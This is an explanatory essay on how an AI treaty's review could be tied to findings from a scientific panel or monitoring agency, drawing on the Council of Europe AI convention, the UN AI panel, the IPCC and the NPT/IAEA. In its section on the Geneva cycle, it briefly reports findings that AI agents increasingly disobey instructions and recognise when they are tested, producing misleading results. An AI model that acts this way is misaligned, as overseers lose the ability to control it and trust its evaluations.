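# Linking the review of an international AI treaty to the findings of a scientific or monitoring agency

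## How treaties are reviewed and changed, and what an agency can contribute

A treaty binds the states that ratify it, meaning those that complete their own approval procedures and then formally consent. Treaties that regulate a hazard or a technology usually let the parties review how the agreement is working and change it, and the parties often rely on a standing body of scientists or inspectors for the facts. Anyone drafting a treaty on artificial intelligence has to decide which findings the states should have when they review the rules, and what should happen to the rules once a finding arrives. No treaty that limits frontier AI (the most capable systems of the day) is in force, so the evidence comes mostly from draft texts and from older treaties on ozone, climate, whaling and weapons.

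A treaty fixes its rules on one date, but the technology keeps changing. Hoxtell (2025), in *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*, calls this the pacing problem. Early on, nobody knows a technology's effects well enough to regulate them with confidence, but if governments wait to find out, the technology becomes established in ways that make it harder to regulate. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states, says in its publicity for its own AI treaty that laws on AI "cannot apply only to the AI we know today".

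Rules that contain a number age fastest. The number that comes up most often for AI is a compute threshold, a limit on how many calculations a developer may use to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). It stands in for capability, because inspectors can count calculations more easily than they can measure what a model is able to do. But better training methods keep lowering the compute that a given capability takes. Suppose a treaty forbids training runs above $10^{25}$ FLOP because models become dangerous at about that size, and suppose that the compute needed for the same capability halves every year. After $t$ years a developer needs

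$C(t) = 10^{25} \times 2^{-t}$

which after five years is about $3 \times 10^{23}$. The developer can then build the very thing the treaty was meant to prevent with a run at three per cent of the limit, and break no rule. (The halving rate is only an illustration. A slower rate delays the problem and does not remove it.) The number can also go wrong in the other direction: if safety methods improve, the limit may end up forbidding runs that no longer worry anybody.

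### Review bodies

A review body is a meeting or organ of a treaty's parties that examines how the treaty is working and can propose or adopt changes. One kind is the review conference, which meets at fixed intervals, typically every three to five years. The parties to the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, for example, hold one every five years. The other kind is the conference of the parties, a standing body of all the parties that meets regularly and takes decisions between reviews. The best-known example is the yearly climate conference under the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change. Some treaties, such as the Chemical Weapons Convention, have both.

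A review conference gives an agency a date to work towards and an agenda that covers the whole treaty, but a finding that comes out a month after the conference closes may not be considered for years. A conference of the parties can consider a finding sooner, but it has no natural point at which it must review whether the rules as a whole still make sense.

Standing conferences tend to come with treaties that leave much to be settled later. *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach*, by Villalobos and Maas, examines the framework convention, a treaty that sets general aims and duties and leaves the specific ones to later agreements called protocols. Such a treaty needs a body to keep negotiations going, so its drafters usually create a conference of the parties and a secretariat. Villalobos and Maas favour a hybrid framework convention for AI, with detailed obligations wherever states already agree. They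 do so partly because a single detailed treaty could lock in the rules on AI for decades, since states have found multilateral treaties hard to amend.

### Amendments and adjustments

An amendment is a change to a treaty's main text. Boockmann and Thurner explain in *Flexibility Provisions in Multilateral Environmental Treaties* that, under the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, an amendment does not bind a state that has not consented to it, unless the treaty provides otherwise. They add that technical annexes often have easier rules. Under such rules, the parties can make an adjustment, which is a change to a number, list or schedule already in the treaty, by a simpler procedure and without fresh ratification.

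The Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, has been changed by both amendment and adjustment. In 2016 its parties agreed in Kigali to control hydrofluorocarbons. The protocol did not cover those gases, so this required an amendment, which binds only the states that ratify it. In 2007 the parties had needed only an adjustment to bring forward the phase-out dates for hydrochlorofluorocarbons, which the protocol already listed.

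How easily a treaty can be changed later depends largely on which provisions its drafters put in the main text and which in an annex. In an AI treaty, lowering a compute threshold from $10^{25}$ to $10^{24}$ FLOP could be an adjustment if the drafters had put the number in an annex with its own procedure for changes. Extending the treaty to the computing that a model uses after training, when it answers questions or works through a task, would probably take an amendment.

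States can also conclude a protocol, a further treaty under the first one that needs its own ratifications. The delay before a further treaty takes effect varies widely. Villalobos and Maas count eleven years from the entry into force of the climate convention to that of its Kyoto Protocol, and twenty-two years to that of the Paris Agreement. The gap between the ozone convention and the Montreal Protocol was four months.

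Boockmann and Thurner draw on the economics of contracts to argue that making every term of a treaty easy to change can discourage states from committing to it. A state that complies with a treaty often does things that it cannot undo. If the other parties can easily rewrite the terms afterwards, it may lose what it has invested in compliance, and a government that foresees this will promise less or stay out. Boockmann and Thurner looked at 400 environmental treaties and supplementary texts and found that amendment rules had become less flexible since the 1970s. They suggest that obligations had grown heavier over the same period, so states had more to protect. They call the analysis exploratory and leave a proper statistical test to others, so the evidence is suggestive at best. Still, the argument applies fairly well to AI. A state that had halted a training programme and lost its engineers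 could not get those years back if the other parties then voted to raise the limit.

### What a panel can know and what an agency can know

Two kinds of institution can supply a review body with facts. A scientific panel assesses and reports on published evidence but has no powers of inspection. The usual model is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. A monitoring agency collects declarations from states, inspects sites or tests equipment, and reports on compliance, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does for nuclear material. A finding is a conclusion that either kind of institution formally reports.

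A scientific panel and a monitoring agency would contribute different findings to a treaty review. A panel could report that a capability which took $10^{25}$ FLOP when the treaty opened for signature now takes a tenth of that. It could not report whether a particular government had exceeded the treaty's limit, because no one publishes that information. A monitoring agency with access to data centres could, but its inspections would not show whether the limit was set at the right level. Every party might comply with a limit that no longer protected anyone, and the agency's annual report would still record no violations.

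Scientific assessment is harder to separate from compliance monitoring for AI than for climate. The companies that build frontier models hold much of the best evidence about them, and a panel restricted to published work would see it late or never. An agency with the right to test models would see it earlier, but confidentiality duties would probably limit what it could tell the conference. Villalobos and Maas list building scientific consensus and monitoring compliance as separate functions that an AI convention could house together. They want an institution that can verify compliance immediately, without waiting for a protocol.

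### Five questions about any link

An agency can be linked to a treaty review in many ways, from sending delegates a report to changing the law immediately. The answers to five questions define the link.

1. Who commissions the finding?
2. When is it due?
3. Must the parties respond to it?
4. By what vote do they decide?
5. What rule applies if they do nothing?

It matters who commissions the finding, because a panel that answers only the parties' questions will not report on a danger they prefer to ignore. The due date matters because of the calendar problem described above. The parties may have no duty to respond to the finding, or they may have to put it on the agenda, or they may have to either adopt the recommendation or give written reasons for not doing so. If changes require consensus, one government can block them, while under majority rule some governments will be outvoted on matters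 they consider vital.

The last question may deserve the most attention, though it gets the least. If a panel recommends cutting the threshold to $10^{24}$ FLOP, one treaty might keep the old limit until the parties vote to replace it. Another might apply the new limit after ninety days unless a party objects, which lawyers call a no-objection procedure or tacit acceptance. Even with the same science and the same states, a government that prefers the old limit could keep it under the first treaty by letting the meeting run out of time, but under the second it would have to object in writing, under its own name. A treaty could also let the limit lapse altogether, in which case the states that wanted to keep it would have to gather the votes.

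### Where AI stands

The closest thing to an AI treaty with a review body is the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, which opened for signature on 5 September 2024 and is meant to keep the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Its negotiators dealt with the pacing problem by keeping the technology out of the text. Hoxtell explains that the duties concern activities over the life of an AI system and their effects on people's rights, so new developments should not require amendments and the political disputes they bring. The Council's cybercrime convention takes the same approach and has lasted for over two decades.

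This works for principles, because a duty such as protecting privacy needs no updating when models improve. But such a duty does not limit what developers may train, and the convention contains no compute threshold and no annex that could hold one. The convention also excludes national defence, does not require parties to apply it to activities that protect their national security, and mostly does not cover systems still in research and development.

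Article 23 of the treaty, which the European Commission's *Annexes to the Proposal for a Council Decision* (2025) reproduce, creates a conference of the parties. Its tasks include considering amendments and helping the parties exchange information on significant technological developments. It has no fixed timetable. The Council of Europe's Secretary General calls a meeting when one is needed, and must call one if requested by more than half of the parties or by the Committee of Ministers, in which the Council's member governments sit. No article creates a scientific panel or an international monitoring agency, but the conference may propose to the Committee of Ministers ways to bring in expertise. Each party reports on its own measures within two years of joining and periodically after that, and designates its own domestic body to oversee compliance.

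This text leaves most of the five questions unanswered. It doesn't require anyone to commission a finding, set a date for one, or oblige the conference to respond to one. Its decision rule is clear and very demanding. Under Article 28, the conference may propose an amendment or give an opinion on someone else's, the Committee of Ministers may approve it, and it enters into force on the thirtieth day after every party has notified its acceptance. Hoxtell writes that the conference could potentially adopt amendments, but Article 28 doesn't give it that power. One party can delay a change indefinitely by not answering, and the old text applies in the meantime. Villalobos and Maas suspect that the convention may prove less adaptive over time, and the need for every party's acceptance would support their view if the principles ever had to change.

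Some of these gaps could be filled later. The parties must agree on the conference's rules of procedure by consensus within a year of the treaty's entry into force, and Hoxtell expects those that ratify early to shape the conference's role. In November 2025 he described discussions about a standing committee on AI and human rights within the Council, which could follow developments and send recommendations to the conference. The committee would be something like a scientific panel, but made up of governments rather than experts.

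None of this operates yet because the convention is not in force. It needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe member states. The EU ratified on 15 May 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026). The Dutch government's treaty database lists 21 signatories and no ratification besides the EU's (Overheid.nl, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*). Under Article 30, the convention takes effect on the first day of the month after a three-month waiting period, so even if four more ratifications arrived in October 2026, it could not take effect before 1 February 2027.

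Ordinary domestic procedure explains part of the delay. But Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026), an article in the Hungarian business press, suggests that governments may also be wary of the conference. The conference would interpret the convention, monitor how states carry it out and gradually form shared expectations, although it would not be a court and could not impose sanctions. This account of governments' motives is conjecture, but if it is right, states are reluctant to accept even a review body that has no agency supporting it and gives every party a veto.

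The UN, by contrast, has a scientific panel on AI but no AI treaty for the panel to serve.

A treaty that limited frontier AI would have to specify how an agency's findings affect its review, and the possible answers fall into five positions. The most cautious is that findings should be only advisory, leaving the parties free to ignore them. Others would keep the monitoring agency separate from the review conference, so that inspectors report on compliance and only governments judge whether the rules still fit. A third group would schedule assessments ahead of each review and require the parties to make a decision in response. Some would let the agency itself change technical limits, such as a compute threshold, within bounds set by the treaty. Others would require a finding only for loosening the rules, through a relaxation condition that keeps restrictions in place until a scientific body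 finds that it is safe to loosen them.

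## The case for findings that advise and do not bind

Those who want findings to stay advisory argue that a scientist who tells governments what to do takes a side in their disputes, and that a government that dislikes the advice will soon question the facts behind it. They also argue that governments are more likely to approve an assessment that doesn't commit them to anything. Under this position, a panel could report that a compute threshold no longer holds back the capabilities that worried its drafters, but the parties would decide whether to lower the threshold, and to what.

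The UN has built its scientific panel on AI this way. UN Transcripts' *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing* (2026), an automatic transcript, covers the General Assembly's first exchange with the panel's co-chairs, on 19 June 2026. Several delegations asked whether the panel would make recommendations. Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian computer scientist who co-chairs the panel and also chairs the separate, non-UN International AI Safety Report, said it would not. He said a panel that made recommendations "would be very quickly politicized" and would struggle to stick to the evidence. India's delegate had already asked the panel to stay away from "political negotiation or policy prescription".

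UN Secretary-General António Guterres made the same distinction when the panel first met in March. In his remarks, published by the United Nations as *Amid Rising Global Tensions, Secretary-General Urges Trusted Scientific Guidance on Artificial Intelligence*, he told the members that an earlier UN advisory body on AI had done policy-oriented work, while theirs was scientific and a foundation for others to build on.

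Some governments want recommendations as well as findings. Uruguay, speaking for the developing countries of the Group of 77 and China, asked in June whether the report would contain "concrete and actionable recommendations", and the Philippines wanted some aimed at developing countries in particular. They have a practical reason, since the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) itself found that most countries, including many advanced economies, lack the expertise to assess frontier models. A government with its own AI institute can work out what policy follows from a neutral assessment, but a government without one has to get its policy advice elsewhere, quite possibly from the companies and larger states on which it already depends. Ressa replied that policy is the governments' job. That fairly describes the mandate, but it doesn't help ministries that have no staff able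 to do this work.

### How resolution 79/325 works

The UN General Assembly adopted Resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), by consensus on 26 August 2025. It sets the terms for two new bodies, the scientific panel and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The Dialogue is a yearly meeting of up to two days where governments, companies, academics and civil society discuss policy. Neither body covers military AI.

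The panel has 40 members, who serve in a personal capacity for three years. The Secretary-General runs an open call and recommends a list of candidates, and the Assembly appoints them. No more than two members may share a nationality or an employer, UN staff may not serve, and members must keep disclosing conflicts of interest. More than 2,600 people applied, according to the United Nations' *FAQ* on the panel. The Assembly appointed the first members in February 2026 amid a dispute.

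The panel produces one summary report each year, which the resolution requires to be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". The report draws on existing research, and the panel has no right to test models or inspect data centres. The panel may also write thematic briefs on subjects it chooses, so states cannot stop it from covering a danger simply by not asking about it.

The panel then presents the report at the Dialogue. Its co-chairs also go before the full Assembly up to twice a year, for the stated purpose of hearing views. Governments comment on the panel's work there, but they do not have to tell the panel what they have done in response.

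The Dialogue has no power to make rules either. Its two co-chairs, ambassadors appointed by the President of the Assembly, choose the main topics and afterwards write a summary, which is published in their names. The resolution contains no request for governments to adopt the summary.

This advisory role gives the panel some freedom. The United Nations FAQ rules out any UN review or approval of the findings, whereas governments approve the summaries of the main climate reports line by line. But freedom from approval does not prove independence, and Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) argue in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* that the panel has yet to show how it secures its independence.

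### The first cycle: Geneva, July 2026

The members first met on 3 March 2026 and published a preliminary report on 1 July. Bengio had warned the Assembly that this report could not be comprehensive and said that the first full annual report would follow in 2027.

The central warning of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report*, according to the report's web page, is that current safeguards cannot keep pace with the growth of AI's capabilities. Several of the findings behind this warning would matter to anyone reviewing a treaty limit. The report cites a study in which the length of certain software tasks that leading systems can complete doubled every four to seven months. It also reports that there is no scientific guarantee that AI agents (systems that plan and act on their own) will obey instructions, and that cases of disobedience are accumulating. Leading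 systems are also getting better at recognising when they are being tested and at producing misleading results.

A review body could infer from this that a limit set two years ago is probably out of date, and that test results may understate how outdated it is. But it could not infer a new limit, because someone would still have to decide how much risk to accept and turn that judgement into a number.

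The panel also describes an evidence dilemma. Policymakers need evidence before they act, but by the time it exists, it may be too late to act. Bengio told the Assembly in June that governments would sometimes have to decide without that evidence, and that the size of the stakes should guide them. This is a problem for a purely advisory system, because the time governments take to consider a finding adds to the delay in producing it.

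Ressa acknowledged another limitation to the Assembly. Forty people who must agree will move towards the centre, she said, so the report represents "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling". A government could reasonably treat the findings as a minimum, but one looking for a reason to wait could point to their mild wording.

The panel presented the report on 6 July, at the opening of the first Dialogue in Geneva. According to *Setting the Scene*, UN Transcripts' automatic transcript of that session, Bengio told the delegates that the report makes no specific policy recommendations and that making them was the delegates' role. He then said, carefully marking it as his own opinion, that the present path of AI development is "seriously dangerous" and that member states "need to wake up". A government that distrusts the panel can now quote its co-chair to dispute the report's neutrality, which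 shows how hard it is in practice to keep findings separate from policy opinions.

Delegations from 163 countries attended, with more than 60 ministers among over 3,000 participants, by the count in CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. The co-chairs, from El Salvador and Estonia, published their summary in September. The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* reproduces the four areas in which they saw "emerging convergence":

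- AI holds promise for development, provided that countries weigh its opportunities against its risks and build capacity as well as access.
- Divides in computing power, data and skills shape which countries benefit, and closing them takes sustained investment.
- Human rights, and the protection of children above all, need attention throughout the life of an AI system.
- No single government, company or institution can govern AI alone.

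These four areas overlap with much of the report, which also covers inequality between countries and harm to children. But they do not include the panel's central warning, that safeguards are falling behind capabilities. The delegates discussed many subjects over two days, and the co-chairs recorded those on which views were coming together. In this way, a finding with no procedure attached can drop out of the process without any government having to reject it.

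Thematic briefs are supposed to make up for the slow yearly cycle. The EU asked in June how the panel would handle developments between reports and proposed nine topics, including cybersecurity and malicious use by non-state actors. Ressa mentioned briefs on the environment, on child safety, and on how well existing AI governance instruments work. The last would be the most useful to a treaty review. The panel had begun publishing briefs by mid-November 2026, according to *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026), a commentary from New York University's Center on International Cooperation.

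### What is due in 2027

The ambassadors of Saint Kitts and Nevis and of South Korea will co-chair the second Dialogue in New York on 3–4 May 2027. According to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* page, the panel's next annual report will inform that meeting.

Under paragraph 8 of the resolution, the new co-chairs must hold consultations among governments "to agree on common understandings on priority areas" for governing AI internationally, which their predecessors did not have to do. The result goes to the high-level review of the Global Digital Compact in September 2027. The Compact is a non-binding agreement on digital cooperation that UN members adopted in 2024, and it called for both the panel and the Dialogue.

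The common understandings are the closest this system comes to a collective answer from states. Paragraph 8 says the co-chairs should take into account the summaries of previous Dialogues and contributions from other stakeholders. It doesn't mention the panel's reports. The United Nations FAQ says the panel's reports and briefs will feed into the Compact review, but the resolution doesn't require this. The resolution does provide a route through the co-chairs' summaries, but the first summary did not list the panel's main warning among its areas of convergence. The Center on International Cooperation suggests that the new co-chairs use the panel's work as a "scientific compass" for the consultations, which they may well do, though they would not have to.

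The negotiators considered a firmer option. Digital Watch's comparison of the drafts, *Third revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI*, reports that the version of 24 June 2025 called for a separate resolution on AI governance before the 2027 review. That resolution would not have bound anyone either, but governments would have had to negotiate and endorse a text. Two months later the Assembly adopted the softer wording about common understandings.

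### What obliges a state to answer

No clause of resolution 79/325 requires a state to respond to a finding or even discuss one. The only request to take the panel's work into consideration is in paragraph 9, which encourages UN agencies to do so when they help countries build capacity. For states, the Assembly's resolutions are in any case mostly recommendations.

A state that ignores the panel's findings breaches no obligation. It doesn't have to vote against a proposal or write down its reasons. If every state does the same, there will still be no rules.

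Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's technology envoy, was more hopeful when the report came out. In the United Nations press release of 1 July, he described the inequalities in the report as "impossible to set aside" now that they were on the record. He has a point, because every government received the same document at the same time, and a diplomat who denies its contents in 2027 will have to contradict 40 experts from 37 countries. But that pressure affects what governments say about the facts, and a government can accept all of them without changing its policy.

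Under paragraph 12, the Assembly may also decide the future of both the panel and the Dialogue at the same review in September 2027. The panel will therefore publish its first full report a few months before governments consider whether to keep it. Nothing suggests that the members have softened their work because of this, and the preliminary report is blunt in places. But advisory status is supposed to keep scientists out of politics, and here it does so only partly.

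### The climate panel and the global stocktake

Climate policy provides the longest test of advisory findings. Two UN bodies set up the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) in 1988, and it has long described its reports as policy-relevant and not policy-prescriptive. Resolution 79/325 uses nearly the same words for the AI panel's work. Unlike the AI panel, the IPCC has a treaty to report to, and that treaty has had a review date since 2015.

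Article 14 of the Paris Agreement requires the parties to take stock of their collective progress in 2023 and every five years after that, in the light of the best available science. The outcome of this global stocktake "shall inform" the parties as they update their climate plans, but each party updates its plan "in a nationally determined manner". Article 4 requires every party to submit a new plan every five years, informed by the stocktake. Rules that the parties agreed in 2018 call for each government to explain how the stocktake informed its plan.

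No one can require a party to the Paris Agreement to adopt a particular target because of an IPCC report. But each party must submit a new plan on a fixed date and explain what it did with the stocktake, so a government that ignores the science has to do so in a document that others will read. The UN's AI arrangement has no equivalent requirement.

The first stocktake ran from late 2021 to December 2023, and the IPCC's sixth assessment came out over roughly the same period. The report on physical science appeared in August 2021, the reports on impacts and on cutting emissions in early 2022, and the synthesis in March 2023. Delegates could question IPCC authors directly in three rounds of technical talks, held in June 2022, November 2022 and June 2023. Two officials then condensed the material into 17 key findings, which the parties had when they negotiated the outcome in Dubai.

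The Dubai decision copied the IPCC's central figures without changing the parties' obligations under the treaty. The parties recognised that limiting warming to 1.5 °C requires cutting global greenhouse gas emissions by 43 per cent by 2030 and 60 per cent by 2035, compared with 2019. They then called on one another to contribute to a list of global efforts, including tripling renewable energy capacity by 2030 and moving away from fossil fuels in energy systems. Because the parties only "recognized" the 43 per cent figure, no government is obliged to deliver any share of that cut. They also let each country decide how to contribute to the listed efforts by adding the words "in a nationally determined manner".

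### The quarrel over a verb, and the quarrel over a calendar

States can resist findings even when the findings commit them to nothing, as happened with the IPCC's 2018 report on 1.5 °C. The parties had asked for the report when they adopted the Paris Agreement, and governments had approved its summary in October 2018. Yet at the climate conference in Katowice that December, Saudi Arabia, the United States, Russia and Kuwait refused to "welcome" the report and would agree only to "note" it. The science negotiations worked by consensus, so four objections were enough to end the talks on that item without a text. A week later, in its closing decision, the conference welcomed the report's "timely completion" instead of the report itself, and invited the parties to use it.

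"Welcoming" the report would not have obliged anyone to make cuts. The four governments still fought over the word, presumably because they expected others to cite it in later negotiations. Advisory status lowers the stakes of a finding but does not remove them, because a government with a lot to lose will consider where the finding may lead. A report that an AI limit is too loose could easily provoke a similar fight. But the objectors gained very little. They could not withdraw the report or stop anyone from using it, and the dispute probably brought it more readers.

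A later dispute, over timing, may do more damage. The second stocktake ends in late 2028, and the IPCC's leadership proposed finishing the three main reports of its seventh assessment by mid-2028. The EU and many small island states supported the proposal. India and Saudi Arabia were among those that objected, arguing that a rushed timetable would shut out research and authors from developing countries. Governments failed to agree on a schedule in Hangzhou in February 2025 and again in Lima that October. The synthesis report would come too late for the stocktake in any case, since the panel had planned it for late 2029.

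The objection about developing countries has merit, and those who raise it may not be trying to delay anything. Whatever their motive, if the reports miss the stocktake, the parties will review their progress using science from the previous cycle. The resolution on the AI panel avoids part of this problem by requiring a report every year, although the date of the Dialogue can move. The first Dialogue was in July and the second is in May, so the panel has ten months between presentations.

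### Whether the advice changed any targets

Governments can ignore advisory findings. Many have ignored the IPCC's, and global emissions were higher in 2023 than when it was founded. A fairer test of an advisory system is whether any government or conference set a stricter target than it would have without the findings. That is hard to prove, but three episodes come reasonably close to proof.

In 2010 the parties to the UN climate convention agreed to keep warming below 2 °C and to review that figure later. From 2013 to 2015 they put questions to scientists in a series of sessions that drew on the IPCC's fifth assessment. The resulting report concluded that 2 °C was not a safe limit, that it should be treated as a line of defence, and that a lower limit would be preferable. Seven months later the Paris Agreement set a goal of well below 2 °C, with efforts towards 1.5 °C. Small island states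 had campaigned for the lower figure for years, and their diplomacy may have mattered more than the report. But the review gave those states a document that other governments had helped to produce.

The second is what happened to the report that four governments would not welcome. One of its main findings was that holding warming to 1.5 °C would mean cutting carbon dioxide emissions by about 45 per cent between 2010 and 2030 and reaching net zero around 2050. At Glasgow in 2021 all the parties, including those four, adopted a decision that recognised the same 45 per cent cut and net zero date. This was three years after the four had blocked the earlier text, and the treaty's rules had not changed in between.

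The best evidence comes from the United Kingdom, where the steps are on record. A week after the 1.5 °C report appeared, the British, Scottish and Welsh governments asked the Climate Change Committee, Britain's statutory adviser, whether their targets were still adequate. In May 2019 the committee recommended net zero emissions by 2050. In June Parliament made this the legal target, replacing an 80 per cent cut. Public protest that spring helped, and ministers had signalled before the report that they would seek the advice. Even so, a finding with no legal force led to a binding national target in under nine months.

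The IPCC's finding was advisory, but its effect in Britain owed much to a domestic procedure that required ministers to respond. Under the Climate Change Act of 2008, ministers who want to change the long-term target must first obtain the committee's advice, and they must publish their reasons if they depart from it.

The plans that followed the first stocktake are less encouraging. The UN climate secretariat examined the new plans of 64 parties in late 2025, and nearly nine in ten of those parties said the stocktake had informed their plans. Together the plans implied that the parties' emissions would be about 17 per cent below 2019 levels by 2035, while the Dubai decision had recognised that global emissions needed to fall by 60 per cent. The figures are not strictly comparable, because the 64 parties account for only about a third of global emissions. But the gap is wide enough to suggest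 that a duty to be informed by a finding is easy to satisfy on paper.

An AI treaty would probably benefit less from advisory findings than the climate regime has. A government persuaded by the IPCC can tighten its own target at once, as Britain did, and it gains cleaner air and perhaps a lead in new industries whether or not others follow. A government persuaded that a compute threshold is too high could also lower it at home, but its developers would then have to stop at the lower limit while foreign competitors could legally keep training up to the old one until the other parties agreed to change it.

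## The case for keeping the monitoring agency apart from the review conference

Those who would keep a monitoring agency apart from the review conference think inspectors should establish facts, such as whether a government has exceeded a training limit. They think inspectors lose credibility if they also take part in the political judgement of whether that limit is still fair to all the countries that accepted it. They also expect governments to give inspectors less access if what the inspectors see is used in a public negotiation. They therefore want the agency to report on compliance to a small council, and a conference of all the parties to settle the terms. The conference could read the agency's findings but would have no duty to act on them.

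Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) monitors compliance, and a conference of the parties reviews the treaty every five years. In 1995 the parties agreed that the IAEA was the competent authority to verify compliance, and that a state that suspected another of breaking the treaty should take its evidence to the Agency.

### What Articles III and VIII require

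The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) recognises five nuclear-weapon states, all of which had exploded a nuclear device before 1967. The other parties give up nuclear weapons in return for access to peaceful nuclear technology and a promise that the five will negotiate on disarmament. Article III, as reproduced in UNODA's *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, requires each non-nuclear-weapon state to conclude a safeguards agreement with the IAEA. Safeguards are the accounting and inspections by which the Agency checks that nuclear material stays in peaceful use. The article refers to the Agency's Statute and "safeguards system" instead of describing inspections itself, so the Agency can develop its methods without amending the treaty.

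Article VIII of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty called for a conference five years after the treaty took effect, to examine whether the parties were living up to it, and let a majority of them ask for another every five years after that. The article doesn't mention the IAEA's findings, and it mentions the agency's Board of Governors only in the rule on amendments. An amendment needs the votes of a majority of all the parties, including every nuclear-weapon state and every party that sits on the Board at the time, and those same states must ratify it before it binds anyone. Since the Board has 35 members, some thirty governments can each veto a change. The parties have never amended the treaty.

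### Where a finding goes

*Exposing Nuclear Non-compliance* describes the procedure under the IAEA's Statute. Inspectors report a breach to the director general, who passes the report to the Board. The Board then decides whether to make a formal finding of non-compliance. If it does, it calls on the state to remedy the breach and reports the case to the UN Security Council and the General Assembly. The Board is obliged to make that report, according to the Vienna research centre VCDNP (2022), which counted six cases of non-compliance up to June 2022.

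The Statute of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), reprinted by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2026), lists the UN bodies to which the agency reports. The review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is not among them. The Statute dates from 1956, twelve years before the treaty. The IAEA sends the conference background papers, and its director general usually speaks there, but neither requires the delegates to decide anything.

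Confidentiality is one reason for reporting to a small council. Safeguards rules collected by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2026) forbid the Agency from passing what it learns in a country to any other state or to the public. Specific information may go to the Board and to staff who need it, and more may be released only if the Board and all the states directly concerned agree. A government that fears for its industrial secrets can accept this more easily than a report to 190 delegations. AI developers would have similar fears about their training methods and their models' weights (the numbers that make up a trained system).

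The Board can also act when the accused state objects, because it decides most matters by majority vote. The review conference works by consensus, so the accused state can use its seat there to block a decision.

The International Atomic Energy Agency cannot punish anyone. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) points out that the Agency supplies information to the UN Security Council, which decides on sanctions or military action. This worked for a time with Iran. An opposition group exposed Iran's secret nuclear work in 2002, the Agency inspected and reported, and several rounds of UN sanctions led to the 2015 agreement that limited the country's nuclear programme. It worked badly with North Korea. The Agency's Board referred North Korea to the Council in February 2003, a month after the country announced that it was leaving the Nuclear Non-Proliferation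 Treaty. The Council imposed no sanctions until 2006, the year North Korea carried out its first nuclear test.

The treaty's own parties did even less about North Korea. At a 2003 meeting to prepare for the next review conference, the chairman kept North Korea's nameplate himself so that the delegates would not have to decide whether the country was still a party.

### Conferences that ended without a document

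The parties to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty have held eleven review conferences since 1975. The conferences in 1980, 1990, 2005, 2015, 2022 and 2026 ended without an agreed final document, and in 1995 the parties extended the treaty indefinitely but could not agree on a review of how it was working. Elbahtimy notes in *The Anatomy of a Gridlock* that three conferences in a row had never failed before 2026. In 2015 the United States objected to a proposed conference on the Middle East. In 2022 Russia objected to references to the Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant in Ukraine, which its troops were occupying.

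The 2026 conference met in New York from 27 April to 22 May, during a war that had begun in February with American and Israeli air strikes on Iran. Iran had still not let inspectors into the sites that the United States bombed in June 2025, according to AP's *Conference at UN to review nuclear nonproliferation treaty fails to reach agreement* (2026). The conference's president, Do Hung Viet of Viet Nam, wrote four drafts of a final document. The first contained long passages on Iran's undeclared nuclear material, the findings against Iran and the attacks on its facilities, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026). The fourth had one paragraph on Iran, with a line saying that Iran could never seek, develop or acquire nuclear weapons. The paragraph was in brackets because delegates still disagreed about it.

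The conference could not reach consensus even on this text. Diplomats told Arms Control Today (*2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*) that the United States insisted on language faulting Iran. Iran refused it, and also objected that the conference president had dropped earlier language condemning the attacks. He never put the document forward for adoption. The United States then tried to save the paragraphs on improving the review process by making them a separate decision. Japan supported this, but Russia and China did not, and the attempt failed. The next conference is due in 2031.

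The failed document would have reaffirmed commitments agreed in 1995, 2000 and 2010 (Arms Control Association, *States Reaffirm Importance of Nonproliferation Treaty, But U.S.-Iran Dispute Blocks Consensus Outcome*, 2026). The newest of these commitments will be 21 years old when delegates next meet. In *The fault lines that persist six months on*, Khotcholava (2026) found the parties still divided in November over disarmament, non-proliferation and peaceful uses, the treaty's main subjects.

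Supporters of separation can cite the events of 2026. Thirteen days after the NPT review conference closed, the IAEA's director general sent the next report on Iran to the Board and the Security Council (IAEA, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement*, 2026). In September the Board voted to report Iran to the Council, having found it in non-compliance in June 2025. The vote was 23 to 3, with eight abstentions (bne IntelliNews, *IAEA board reports Iran to Security Council*, 2026). If the Agency had needed the conference's approval for either step, Iran could have blocked it in May. The safeguards agreements also stayed in force. On the conference's last day, Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, reminded reporters that the parties' legal obligations did not depend on a final document.

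The separation did not keep the Agency's findings out of the conference, though, and one of them contributed to its failure. Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, concludes that review conferences should stop focusing on regional disputes, even if they cannot ignore them. That would divide the work more cleanly, but a conference that left out every disputed finding would hardly have reviewed the treaty, even if it reached agreement. Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026) quotes Richard Gowan of the International Crisis Group complaining that each draft was "less and less anchored in the realities of current conflicts".

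### How the inspection rules changed after Iraq

The rules on inspection offer stronger evidence for separation. Before 1991 IAEA inspectors regularly visited Iraq and checked the nuclear material that Iraq had declared. After the Gulf War the Security Council gave them far wider powers, and they discovered that Iraq had secretly been trying to enrich uranium for a bomb. Some of the work had taken place at Tuwaitha, a site they routinely visited, in buildings they had no reason to enter. The inspectors had mostly followed the rules, but the rules concentrated on declared material in declared places, so a government could hide a weapons program by not declaring it.

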